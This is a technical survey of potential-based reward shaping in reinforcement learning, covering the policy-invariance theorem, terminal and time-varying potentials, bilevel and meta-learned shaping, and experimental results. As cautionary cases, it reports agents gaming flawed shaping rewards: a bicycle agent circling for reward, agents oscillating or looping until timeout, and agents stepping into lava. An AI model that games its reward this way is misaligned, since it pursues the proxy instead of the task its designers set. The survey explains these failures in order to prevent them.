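# Learning Reward-Shaping Potentials by Meta-Learning and Bilevel Optimization

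## Reward shaping, potential functions and learning at two levels

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In reward shaping, the designer adds an extra reward during training to the one that defines the task, hoping that the agent will learn faster. The extra reward can also teach the agent to do something else entirely. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that this never happens when the extra reward equals the discounted change, from one state to the next, in some function of the state, called the potential function. Designers at first wrote potential functions by hand. Later methods use an optimizer to adjust the shaping according to how well agents do after training on it, but the resulting extra reward does not necessarily have this form.

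### The decision problem

A Markov decision process, the standard model of such problems, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, moves to a state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ and receives the reward $R(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action. $R$ is the *task reward*, which defines what the designer wants and is the only measure of how well the agent has done.

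A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, either one action per state or a probability for each. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

$$U = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. A policy's *true return* is its expected return when only task rewards are summed.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ gives the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ gives the same quantity for an agent that takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

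$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\right]$$

An optimal policy has the highest value attainable from every state. Choosing the action with the highest optimal action value $Q^*$ in each state gives such a policy. The Q-learning algorithm keeps a table of estimates of $Q^*$. After each move, it shifts the entry for $(s,a)$ a little toward $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted highest estimate for the next state.

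### Sparse rewards and the circling bicycle

In that update, a reward affects the values of earlier states one move at a time. If the only reward comes at the end of a long sequence, an agent that has never reached the end has nothing to learn from, and after its first success most of its table is still blank. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) deals with such a sparse reward. The agent writes a mathematical proof for the proof checker Lean and receives the outcome reward only when the proof is finished. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, used a smaller case, in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole on it from falling. The environment gives a reward of −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. They added a *shaping reward* of 0.1 for every push in the direction the pole was leaning, since such pushes bring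 it closer to upright. The agent trains on $R + F$, where $F$ is the shaping reward, but the designer judges it on $R$.

A hint that looks as sensible as the pole reward can go badly wrong, and the standard example is a bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and then drive it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal and gave it no penalty for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to the passage that Klassen (2016) quotes from their paper in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each lap earned net reward, because part of the circle brought the bicycle nearer to the goal and the rest carried no penalty.

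Klassen illustrates the problem with a row of positions that has a goal at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. The designer then adds a bonus of 3 for every step to the right, so the net reward is +2 for a step to the right and −1 for a step to the left. An agent that moves back and forth between two positions gains 1 per round trip without limit, so doing this forever earns more than going to the goal.

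### Potential-based shaping

The repair is to charge on the way back what the designer paid on the way out. Give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and set

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In Klassen's row, with $\gamma = 1$ and potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right, the agent still gets a shaping reward of 3 for each step to the right and now loses 3 for each step to the left. A round trip lowers the total reward by 2, as it did without shaping.

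Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping of this form gives *policy invariance*: the optimal policies with shaping are exactly those without it. The proof takes a few lines. Follow any sequence of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last enters the sum twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives in the state and a minus sign when it departs. Both times it carries the same power of $\gamma$, so the two cancel (a sum like this is a telescoping sum). If the sequence runs forever, $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent did along the way. Averaging over the sequences that a policy $\pi$ produces from a state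 $s$ gives

$$V^\pi_{R+F}(s) = V^\pi_R(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad Q^\pi_{R+F}(s,a) = Q^\pi_R(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

for every policy, good or bad. The shaped return is the true return minus the potential of the start state. Two policies whose true returns from a given state differ by 5 still differ by 5 with shaping. The entire ranking therefore survives and not just its top, and Klassen draws the practical consequence that a nearly optimal policy for the shaped problem is nearly optimal for the task. In the second identity $\Phi(s)$ does not depend on the action, so the best action in each state stays the best.

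*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) shows that a loop can earn shaping reward, correcting a common overstatement of this result. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that stays forever in a state with potential −10 collects $0.9 \times (-10) + 10 = 1$ on every step, for a discounted total of 10. Every other policy that starts in that state also collects a discounted total of 10 in shaping rewards, so shaping gives staying no advantage over the alternatives.

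The second half of the theorem is about necessity. If $F$ depends only on $s$, $a$ and $s'$ and is not a potential difference, then there exist transition probabilities and a task reward for which no policy that is optimal with shaping is optimal without it. Bahrpeyma states that the potential form is necessary, up to rescaling the reward by a positive constant or shifting it by a fixed amount, if the designer assumes nothing about the transitions or the task reward.

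This half concerns the worst environment that someone could pair with $F$, so it does not imply that every shaping reward outside the potential family is harmful in every environment. In a particular environment, such a reward may do no damage. For example, if $F$ never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size, it changes the gap between two policies' returns by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and a task whose best policy leads by more than that keeps its best policy. Without the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides, one has to check in each environment whether the shaping reward changes the objective.

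Invariance also does not determine how fast the agent learns. A bad $\Phi$ can slow learning by an arbitrary amount (*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, 2026).

### Two conditions on the guarantee

Many tasks run in episodes that end after finitely many steps, and then $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ does not vanish. It depends on the final state, and therefore on the agent's actions. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two terminal states. One has reward 0 and potential 1000, and the other has reward 100 and potential 10. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, the shaped rewards for entering them are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$. For any $\gamma$ above 10/99 (roughly 0.1), the agent prefers the state with reward 0.

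Grześ's rule sets the *terminal potential* $\Phi(s_N)$ to zero, whatever state a trajectory stops in. The last move then cancels any potential the agent has accumulated, so the shaped return is again the true return minus $\Phi(s_0)$. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final move, but that fails because the same imbalance can arise among the states just before the end.

The rule also applies to states other than goals. If the designer cuts off every episode after a fixed number of steps, the state at the cut-off counts as terminal for that trajectory, though it may keep its ordinary potential in other trajectories that pass through it. A task with a single goal also needs the rule when $\gamma$ is below 1, because $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ then varies with the number of steps the agent took. Klassen's row, in which the goal has potential 9, does not need the rule because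 it has one goal and no discounting, so the leftover term is the same for every policy that reaches the goal.

The other condition matters for any potential that changes while the agent learns, as an optimized one usually does. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, index the potential by time and pair its terms like this:

$$F_t = \gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$$

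The shaping reward uses the potential each state had when the agent arrived there. The arrival term of one move and the departure term of the next then use the same version of $\Phi$, so they cancel as before, and the shaped return equals the true return minus $\Phi_0(s_0)$. If the designer instead computes both terms of a move from one version of $\Phi$ and both terms of the next move from another, the sum keeps a remainder. The shaping reward must also use the same $\gamma$ as the agent's updates.

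Devlin and Kudenko's argument does not require the potential to converge. Their proof, and their demonstrations with random potentials that never stabilized, answered a claim then in print that the potential had to converge before the agent could. The cancellation also does not depend on what causes the potential to change, and Bahrpeyma's survey includes an outer optimization loop among the permissible causes. The survey cautions, however, that if $\Phi_t$ depends on something internal to the learner, such as its current value estimates, the guarantee applies to a larger process that includes those estimates and does not by itself imply invariance in the original decision process.

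### Optimizing the shaping

The theorem leaves the choice of $\Phi$ open. Ng, Harada and Russell tested potential-based shaping on a grid world where each step gave a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal in squares, divided by 0.8, which is a fair estimate of the optimal value. Defining it requires knowing where the goal is and how reliably the agent moves. For theorem proving, *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* describes an ideal potential that increases with the value of the state, rising along correct steps and dropping sharply at the first error. The true value function is unknown before training, and the paper uses this potential only as a model of a good signal, without claiming the theorem's guarantee.

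The alternative is to learn the shaping, which means putting one learning problem around another. The general form is *bilevel optimization*. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the policy and $\eta$ for the parameters of the shaping reward $F_\eta$. Write $J(\theta)$ for the true return and $\tilde J(\theta,\eta)$ for the expected return with shaping included. The problem is then

$$\max_\eta \; J(\theta^*(\eta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\eta) \in \arg\max_\theta \tilde J(\theta,\eta).$$

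The *inner level* trains the agent on the shaped reward. The *outer level* chooses the shaping and scores each choice by the trained agent's true return or, in some methods, by how fast the agent learns. Hu and colleagues formulated this problem for a *shaping weight function* $z_\eta(s,a)$, which multiplies a shaping reward $f(s,a)$ supplied by a designer, so that the agent trains on $R + z_\eta f$. Because their outer score excludes the shaping reward, the outer level can in principle drive the weight to zero if $f$ is harmful. In practice, they alternate between a round of policy training and an adjustment of the weights, since fully training an agent for every candidate $\eta$ would take far too much computation.

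*Meta-learning* has the same two levels but draws its inner problems from a distribution of related tasks, such as mazes with different layouts. The learner practises on a sample of tasks and then faces new ones. One popular algorithm, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning or MAML, looks for initial parameters $\psi$ from which a single gradient step already does well on a typical task:

$$\min_\psi \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}}\left[L_{\mathcal{T}}\left(\psi - \alpha\nabla L_{\mathcal{T}}(\psi)\right)\right]$$

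Here $L_{\mathcal{T}}$ is the loss on task $\mathcal{T}$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient step inside the brackets is the inner level, and the minimization outside is the outer level. *Learning Task-Distribution Reward Shaping with Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2021) builds on MAML with a network that supplies a potential function. The tasks share a set of states but not necessarily a set of actions, so a potential learned on some tasks can shape the reward in a new task with different actions.

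Either way, the outer level has to find out how a change in the shaping would have changed what the agent learned. This is less direct than ordinary gradient ascent, because $\eta$ does not appear in the true return $J(\theta)$ and acts on it only through training. Suppose that the agent makes one update, $\theta' = \theta + \alpha\nabla_\theta\tilde J(\theta,\eta)$. By the chain rule, the *meta-gradient* is

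$$\frac{dJ(\theta')}{d\eta} = \nabla_{\theta'} J(\theta')^{\top}\,\frac{d\theta'}{d\eta}, \qquad \frac{d\theta'}{d\eta} = \alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 \tilde J(\theta,\eta)}{\partial\theta\,\partial\eta}.$$

The factor $d\theta'/d\eta$ measures how a small change in the shaping would have altered the update, and $\nabla_{\theta'}J$ measures how that alteration would affect task reward. In the pole example, suppose a larger shaping reward for pushing left in certain states makes the agent push left more often there. If pushing left in those states keeps the pole up, the product of the two factors is positive and the outer level raises that shaping reward.

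The formula for $d\theta'/d\eta$ treats $\theta$, the policy before the update, as a constant. Hu and colleagues do this in one of their algorithms, which takes less computation but ignores the influence of earlier shaping on $\theta$. Another of their algorithms carries that influence forward from round to round, which makes the derivative more accurate but takes more computation. An *implicit gradient* method assumes that the inner level has converged and computes the derivative from the condition that $\nabla_\theta\tilde J = 0$ at the solution, so it doesn't need to store the steps of training.

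The bilevel problem does not require $F_\eta$ to be a potential difference. If $\eta$ parameterizes $\Phi$ and the terminal and time-pairing conditions hold, then fully solving the inner level gives an optimal policy for the task for any $\eta$, and the outer level can influence only how the agent learns it. If $\eta$ parameterizes a weight, as with Hu and colleagues, then $z_\eta f$ is in general not a potential difference even where $f$ is one. The inner optimum can then change, and only the outer score guards against failures like the bicycle agent that rode in circles. The *shaper*, the part of the system that sets the shaping reward, may be a learned function, an outer optimizer or a second agent. In each case the guarantee depends on what the shaper optimizes and on whether the reward it produces is still a difference of potentials.

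## What changing a potential can and cannot do for a learner

The potential form prevents an outer optimizer from changing the agent's goal, but it also removes most of what the optimizer could have improved. What the optimizer can still improve depends on how the agent learns, and in the simplest case, exact training, it cannot improve anything.

### A flat outer objective

For a potential $\Phi_\eta$ with parameters $\eta$ and a terminal potential of zero, the relation between shaped and true return becomes, in the notation of the bilevel problem,

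$$\tilde J(\theta,\eta) = J(\theta) - \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi_\eta(s_0)\right].$$

The last term does not contain $\theta$, because the start state does not depend on the policy, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes. The best policies are therefore the same for every $\eta$ and all have the same true return, so the outer score $J(\theta^*(\eta))$ does not depend on $\eta$ and its gradient is zero everywhere.

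If the agent follows the exact gradient, the potential has no effect on learning, even when the inner level is stopped early. Differentiating the equation above with respect to $\theta$ removes $\eta$, so two agents with the same initial parameters but different potentials pass through identical policies. If one ends in a poor local optimum, so does the other. The mixed derivative $\partial^2\tilde J/\partial\theta\,\partial\eta$ is therefore zero, and because it is a factor in both the meta-gradient for one update and the implicit gradient, they are zero too.

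The result also covers agents that cannot represent the optimal policy or cannot see the whole state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, point out that the potentials cancel along every trajectory, whatever information the agent used to choose its actions. Their agents see only a small window of a grid, and the environment stops each episode after 324 steps without setting the last potential to zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this leftover potential can change the difference between two policies' returns by at most about 0.08 times the largest potential.

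Outer objectives have flat regions for other rewards too. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) note that a small change in a reward function often doesn't change the converged policy. They add a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the inner objective, which makes the inner solution shift smoothly when the reward changes. The penalty doesn't help with a potential, because it is the same function of $\theta$ for every $\eta$, so the penalized solution still doesn't move when $\eta$ changes.

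### With sampled full returns, only the noise changes

In practice agents estimate the gradient from episodes. A basic policy-gradient method makes each action more or less likely in proportion to the return that followed it:

$$\hat g = \sum_t \psi_t\, G_t, \qquad \psi_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad G_t = \sum_{j \ge t} \gamma^{j-t} r_j$$

Shaping replaces $G_t$ by $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$, since all later potentials cancel. The potential then does the job of a *baseline*, a number that depends on the state and that the method subtracts from the return before using it. A baseline has no effect on average. Given the state, the mean of $\psi_t$ is

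$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

so the term $\psi_t\Phi(s_t)$ averages to zero. Gupta and colleagues prove this as their Property 1: potential-based shaping leaves the expected update unchanged and can raise its variance.

A one-step task with two actions shows how much a potential can change the variance of the update. One action earns 1 and the other earns 0. The policy has a single parameter and currently picks each action with probability ½, so $\psi$ is ½ for the good action and −½ for the bad one. Without shaping, the update is ½ for the good action and 0 for the bad one, with mean ¼ and variance 1/16. A potential of ½ makes both updates ¼, so the variance is zero. A potential of 3 makes them −1 and 1½. The mean is still ¼, but the variance is now 25/16, and half of the updates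 point the wrong way.

Gupta and colleagues show that in such one-step tasks, the variance always rises if the potential is positive and more than twice the reward of every action. They suspect this is common early in training when the designer uses the optimal value function as the potential, because a mediocre policy collects much less reward than the optimal value.

How much can an outer optimizer gain by reducing the noise? The following answer is an inference from Property 1, which Gupta and colleagues do not draw themselves. Let the agent take one step of size $\alpha$, write $\bar g$ for the mean of $\hat g$, $\Sigma_\eta$ for its covariance and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, and expand the true return after the step:

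$$\mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta + \alpha\hat g)\right] = J(\theta) + \alpha\,\nabla J^{\top}\bar g + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\left(\bar g^{\top} H \bar g + \operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma_\eta)\right) + O(\alpha^3)$$

The potential affects the expected gain through $\Sigma_\eta$ and the higher-order terms, so its influence starts at order $\alpha^2$. If the step size is halved and the number of steps doubled, the policy moves about as far as before, but the potential's total influence roughly halves. The sign of that influence depends on the curvature of $J$. Less noise gives a higher expected return near a peak, but more noise does where $J$ curves upward, so an outer score taken after a single step can favour the worse baseline.

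The meta-gradient is hard to estimate for the same reason. The derivative of one sampled update with respect to $\eta$ is $-\alpha\sum_t \psi_t\,\partial\Phi_\eta(s_t)/\partial\eta$, which has mean zero. The signal in the estimate is of order $\alpha^2$ and the noise is of order $\alpha$, so the outer level needs more episodes to separate them when the agent takes smaller steps.

### In a table of values, a different starting point

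Q-learning does not use full returns, and here a potential can matter a great deal, though in a way that needs no shaping reward. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners. One starts from a table $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives shaping rewards. The other receives none and starts from $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$. Suppose that at some moment the second table $Q'$ still exceeds the first table $Q$ by exactly $\Phi$, and that both learners process the same move from $s$ to $s'$. The error that drives the shaped learner's update is

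$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\max_{a'} Q'(s',a') - Q'(s,a),$$

and the right-hand side is the error of the other learner. Both tables change by the same amount, so the gap stays at $\Phi$ after every update.

The gap is the same for all actions in a state, so both learners choose each action with the same probability if their rule for choosing depends only on differences between the values within a state. Wiewiora calls such rules advantage-based. They include greedy choice, ε-greedy choice (usually the highest-valued action, occasionally a random one) and softmax choice, which is random but favours higher values. The result also holds for Sarsa and other methods that learn from differences between successive estimates.

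The equivalence between shaping and setting initial values requires a table with an entry for each state-action pair, the same learning rate for both learners, and a potential that stays fixed. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) restates an earlier finding that no choice of initial values reproduces a potential that changes during learning. The equivalence therefore does not cover an outer loop that revises $\Phi$ during a run, even if the loop pairs the terms correctly and keeps policy invariance.

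*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) concludes from Wiewiora's theorem that shaping leaves learning efficiency unchanged. This holds only in comparison with a learner whose initial Q-table already includes the potential. Compared with an unshaped learner that starts from $Q_0$, the shaped learner effectively starts from different values, which can greatly affect how quickly it learns. Wiewiora cites results showing that, in tasks with a goal, an agent whose initial values are below the optimal ones may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to find the goal, and that optimistic initial values reduce this to polynomial time in deterministic environments.

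So for a tabular learner, the outer optimizer chooses one starting value per state. This choice can help the learner a lot, because the starting values guide exploration.

### Learners that cut the return short

Most current policy-gradient agents also avoid full returns. They train a *critic*, a second function $V$ that estimates the value of the current policy, and use its estimate in place of rewards that have not arrived yet (this is bootstrapping). Suppose first that there is no critic and that the agent simply adds up the next $k$ shaped rewards. The sum is

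$$\sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\gamma^l r_{t+l} + \gamma^k\Phi(s_{t+k}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

When the return is truncated, the potential of the last state replaces the missing part. This potential depends on the actions the agent took to reach that state, so it is no longer a baseline, and it changes the average update. Its effect is now of order $\alpha$. If $\Phi$ is a good estimate of the value, the truncated sum is almost as good as the full one.

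Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, made this smooth by discounting shaped rewards with $\gamma\lambda$ instead of $\gamma$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. For a general potential the contribution of the shaping works out to

$$-\Phi(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l\ge 1}\gamma^l\lambda^{l-1}\,\Phi(s_{t+l}).$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the potential acts only as a baseline. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the potentials of later states also affect the estimate. Schulman and colleagues set $\Phi$ equal to the critic's current estimate and obtained generalized advantage estimation, which many agents now use to evaluate actions. These agents already shape their reward with a potential they learn during training, so a potential supplied from outside has to improve on the learned one.

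A critic can also cancel the outside potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that once a critic trained on shaped rewards has converged to $V - \Phi$, its errors equal those of an unshaped agent with critic $V$. Shaping therefore helps only while the critic is still inaccurate.

How long that takes depends on what the critic can represent. If $\Phi$ is close to the true value, the critic only has to learn a function close to zero, which is easy for a neural network. But if $\Phi$ depends on information missing from the critic's input, $V - \Phi$ may be harder to learn than $V$. Wiewiora left this case open in 2003, suggesting that potentials might still help agents with a restricted representation of the state. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* cites other researchers' proof that certain kinds of shaping make learning more efficient for agents that plan with a learned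 model of the environment.

### The optimal value function as potential

If the learner looks only a short way ahead, the best thing to tell it is what lies beyond. Ng, Harada and Russell already remarked that $\Phi = V^*$, the optimal value function, is a particularly good choice. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, worked out what it does to the immediate reward. Averaged over the next state, the shaped reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

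$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\right] - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a') \le 0.$$

It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other.

Consider a chain of three states in which a step forward from the third reaches the goal and earns 1. All other task rewards are 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The optimal values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With these as potentials, the agent receives the following rewards (task reward included):

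| State | Potential | Step forward | Wait | Step back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.81 | 0 | −0.081 | – |
| Second | 0.9 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.171 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.19 |

Waiting in the first state, for instance, earns $0.9 \times 0.81 - 0.81 = -0.081$. Even the step into the goal earns 0, because the potential lost in that step cancels the task reward of 1. An agent in the first state would normally have to connect its choice with a reward three moves away, but with shaping it can choose correctly every time by maximizing only the next reward.

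The identity holds on average, so in a random environment an optimal action followed by bad luck can still earn a negative reward. A fair objection is that anyone who knows $V^*$ has already solved much of the problem. Zou and colleagues reply that they learn $V^*$ on training tasks to shape rewards on new ones, and that an agent without a model of the environment cannot choose actions from $V^*$ alone, even if it is exact.

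The 2019 paper states as a theorem that this potential is optimal for credit assignment and learning efficiency, but the proof establishes only the sign of each immediate reward. How quickly an agent benefits from that depends on the agent. A full-return policy-gradient method, for example, gets only a baseline from $V^*$, and possibly a bad one. The version published in 2021 keeps the result about immediate rewards as the theorem and calls the credit assignment only "arguably optimal".

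For Q-learning, Müller and Kudenko found that $V^*$ can fail too. If every entry of the table starts at the same value $Q_{\text{init}}$, the first visit to a non-terminal move raises its entry only if the shaped reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$. In the chain, a starting value of −1 gives a threshold of −0.1. Waiting in the first state earns −0.081, so if the agent happens to wait first, the entry for waiting rises. If it keeps waiting, that entry climbs toward −0.81, which is still higher than the −1 of the untried step forward. A greedy agent would wait forever, and an ε-greedy one has to find the right move by chance. A starting value of +1 gives a threshold of 0.1, which is above every reward for moves within the chain, so the entries for those moves fall when first tried and the agent has to try each move repeatedly. The good starting values lie just below zero, where the entries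 for correct moves rise and the others fall.

In Müller and Kudenko's experiment on a 25-by-25 grid with $\Phi = V^*$, agents with initial action values of −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. Agents with initial values of 0 converged quickly but took much longer to settle, because untried actions looked as good as the optimal ones. Moving the initial values just 0.01 away from zero removed that problem.

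Since potentials and starting values are interchangeable here, one can also shift the potential instead of changing the starting values in the table. Adding $b/(\gamma-1)$ to the potential of every non-terminal state adds $b$ to the reward of every move between such states, without changing the ranking of policies. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a grid with reward only at the goal, using starting values of −1, 0 and 1. In each case, only the $b$ that matched the starting value led to the optimal route within 250,000 steps.

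With the task reward changed to −1 per step, the matching shift made runs either converge very quickly or not at all. This shift requires large negative potentials, so an agent collects a large positive reward wherever an episode ends, and some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had run out of time. Shifting the potential had an effect in DQN too, a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network. On the pole-balancing task, shifts of zero or below helped, while positive shifts kept performance near zero. On Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, agents reliably solved the task only with shifts of 0 and 1.

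### Scoring a potential by speed

An outer objective for potentials has to measure learning speed, because all potentials give the same final performance after complete training. It can use the true return after a fixed, fairly small number of updates, the area under the learning curve, or the number of steps an agent needs to reach a given return.

For their more general learned rewards, Gupta and colleagues instead let the outer level also choose the inner agent's discount factor, and they subtract a penalty that grows with it. This favours rewards that produce good policies even in a short-sighted agent. They didn't aim for dense rewards in general, since a reward of −1 in every state but the goal is dense but doesn't indicate where the goal is. By their standard, the potential in the chain example is as good as a reward can be.

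How much a potential speeds up learning depends on the learner. A potential that suits a value table initialized at zero can be useless for one initialized at −1, and a potential that helps an agent with short rollouts may only add noise for one that learns from full returns. A potential optimized for one learner may therefore not work well for another.

### What potentials did in experiments

Tests with hand-written potentials suggest how much a potential can speed up learning. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot to run. They used PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm with a critic, with $\lambda = 0.95$ and rollouts of 24 steps, so a potential could affect the average update. Three hints encouraged the robot to keep its torso upright, keep it at a certain height and keep its legs symmetric.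 One group of agents received the hints as extra rewards, another received them as potentials, and a third trained without them.

Over ten runs each, the potentials made learning only marginally faster. Their clearer benefit was consistency. The variance of the final reward between runs was 0.946 with potentials, 1.905 with direct rewards and 2.025 without hints. Multiplying a hint's weight by anything from 0.1 to 10 also did much less harm when the hint was given as a potential. Agents that received the height hint as a direct reward ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the suggested 0.60, while those that received it as a potential ran at 0.639 and earned more of the task reward.

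Jeon and colleagues did not use strictly potential-based shaping. They found training unstable with the correct discount, so they used $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ even though the agent itself discounted by 0.99. Compared with the correct form, this adds 1% of $\Phi(s')$ to the reward at every step, and they accept that it technically gives up policy invariance.

*RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping agents within safety rules while they learn, reports that in one grid world an automatically constructed potential made the paper's own method slightly unstable and left it with a suboptimal policy. With a comparison method based on Q-learning, the agent retreated to the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward.

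The most careful recent test is that of Khabibullaev and Dandekar, who registered their comparisons in advance and ran 160 training runs with PPO. The agent has to cross a 9-by-9 grid through the single gap in a barrier, which is either a wall or a strip of lava that ends the episode. It sees a window of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 squares. One potential was based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest path around obstacles. As a control, a bonus paid the agent for getting closer in a straight line and charged nothing for moving away. The table gives the average success rate over the whole of training, which is a measure of speed, with ten runs per entry:

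| Shaping | Lava, 7×7 | Lava, 5×5 | Wall, 7×7 | Wall, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| One-way bonus | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | – |

The control repeats the circling-bicycle problem, and none of its 20 runs learned the task. On the lava map, the shortest-path potential, which ranks squares much as the optimal value function would, sped up learning with both windows. Its advantage over no shaping was clear with the smaller window (p = 0.007) but only just significant with the larger one (p = 0.0499). Unshaped agents on this map mostly failed because they never found the gap, so a hint about the route could help them. On the wall map, unshaped agents already did well and had little room to improve.

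However, shaping can also hurt early learning. Both potentials are negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where the potential must be zero, so stepping into lava earns a positive shaping reward. Halfway along the route, the straight-line potential gives about +0.5 for stepping into lava and +0.12 for the best step toward the goal. The shaping rewards add up to the same total over a whole episode however it ends, so dying is never optimal, but an agent early in training has not yet learned this. During the first 500,000 steps with the larger window, 53% of episodes under the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with 29% under the shortest-path potential and 23% without shaping.

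In three of the ten runs behind the 0.65 in the last column, the agent never learned and walked in loops until time ran out. One possible cause was the small positive reward that an agent gets for standing still where the potential is negative. In these runs, an episode of looping earned a higher undiscounted total reward than one that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by raising the potential by 1 in all non-terminal states, which turns the reward for standing still into a penalty, but two of ten new runs still failed in the same way. They suggest that an agent with a small window may be unable to learn $V - \Phi$, or that their software's rescaling of rewards interferes with the shaping, but they have tested neither.

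## Learning the potential function across tasks and training runs

Khabibullaev and Dandekar could write a shortest-path potential because they had a map of the grid. An agent in an unfamiliar maze has no map, but it may have solved other mazes, and the values it learned there can supply a potential that no one has to design by hand. The methods below learn the potential, most from earlier tasks and one from earlier episodes of the same training run.

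### One potential fitted to many solved tasks

In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2006) had agents practise on a sequence of fairly easy tasks to learn a shaping function for harder ones. Values don't transfer directly when each task has its own states, since position 14 on one building's map is unrelated to position 14 on another's. The agent therefore describes every situation in two ways. The *problem-space* description, such as a position on a map, distinguishes the states of the present task. The *agent-space* description consists of sensor readings that mean the same in every task, such as the temperature. A robot that searches different buildings for a source of heat can learn that warm places have high values, even though the buildings' maps are unrelated.

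The agent first solves a task with ordinary reinforcement learning, learning a value $v$ for each state it visits. It pairs each value with the sensor reading $d$ in that state and uses supervised learning to fit a function $L(d)$ to the pairs. In the next task, the agent uses $L$ to set the initial value of each new state, which is equivalent, by Wiewiora's result, to using $L$ as the potential.

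Within any one task, the sensor reading $d(s)$ depends only on the state, so $L(d(s))$ is an ordinary potential function. Shaping with it therefore leaves the optimal policies unchanged as long as the terminal potential is zero, even if $L$ is crude or the sensors give the same reading in very different states.

*Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features* (Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto, 2012) tested the method on tasks in which the agent slides and turns a rod past obstacles until its tip touches a target. Each action gives a reward of −1, and reaching the target gives 1000. Five beacons emit signals that weaken with distance, and the tip of the rod senses all five. In one series of tasks, the first beacon was always at the target and the others were placed at random. $L$ was either a linear function of the five signals, with 6 parameters, or a quadratic one, with 11.

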